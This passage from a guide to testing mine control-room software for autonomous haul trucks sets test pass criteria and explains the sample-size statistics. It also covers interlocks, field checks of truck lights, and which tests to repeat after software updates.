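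| Controller tries to suspend both trucks within 60 seconds of the first call | At least 22 of 24 |
| Controller correctly answers what would make the trucks move | At least 11 of 12 |
| Controller holds the truck at the rock until someone checks the camera or the road | At least 20 of 24 |
| Average time for routine requests | No more than 10% longer than with the present display |

A single failure on either of the "never" criteria fails the whole test. The designers then have to change the interface and repeat the test with other controllers, because the original 24 will recognise the trap. The criterion for the rock is more lenient because it is difficult to spot a wrong reason that is stated confidently. If fewer than 20 controllers spot it, the software shouldn't release a truck after such a stop until the controller has looked at the camera picture.

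Even if all 24 controllers avoid a fatal mistake, the test can't rule out a mistake rate of nearly one in eight at the usual 95% confidence level. If each controller has a probability p of making such a mistake, the chance that all 24 avoid it is (1 − p)²⁴, which is still 5% when p is about 0.12. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 controllers without a fatal mistake, far more than most mines employ.

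The mine therefore needs a lock as well as a good display. For example, the software could keep a truck from moving until the technician working on it has signed off. Engineers can test this lock automatically in 10,000 simulated combinations of modes, link failures and commands. If it never fails, the same calculation puts its failure rate below about 0.03% in situations like those simulated, though a fault that nobody thought to simulate could still defeat it.

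The simulator also can't show whether a technician can read the truck's lights. Technicians should do that part of the test beside a real truck, secured so that it can't move, in bright sun, at night and in dust. They have a few seconds to look at the lights and say whether the truck is safe to board.

### Checks after a software update

The legal definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan. A planned update could change when a truck restarts without counting as a substantial modification, so a mine shouldn't assume that anyone has reassessed the interface. The mine's contract should require the supplier to list every change to modes, stop reasons, restart conditions, alarms and operating limits.

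The mine can then choose its tests according to what has changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording, colours or layout | Questions with the screen on and off, and a timed search for a stopped truck |
| Obstacle detector or route planner | Replays of recorded stops, checking each reason against its known cause |
| Radio or positioning software | Lost links, frozen positions and unconfirmed commands |
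| Modes or restart conditions | The full two-truck test and the automatic lock tests, followed by training before release |

Small updates can add up, so it makes sense to repeat the full test once a year even if no single change seemed to require it. The mine should also check labels that an update does not change. For example, "Waiting for link" means something different if trucks that used to wait for a controller now restart by themselves.

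Changes to restart behaviour should go to the whole fleet at once, during a planned stop, after the mine has tested them in the simulator and on a truck in a closed area. Updating a few trucks first limits the damage if the update goes wrong, but if five trucks restart by themselves while the other 20 wait for a command, the controller and the technicians have to remember which is which.
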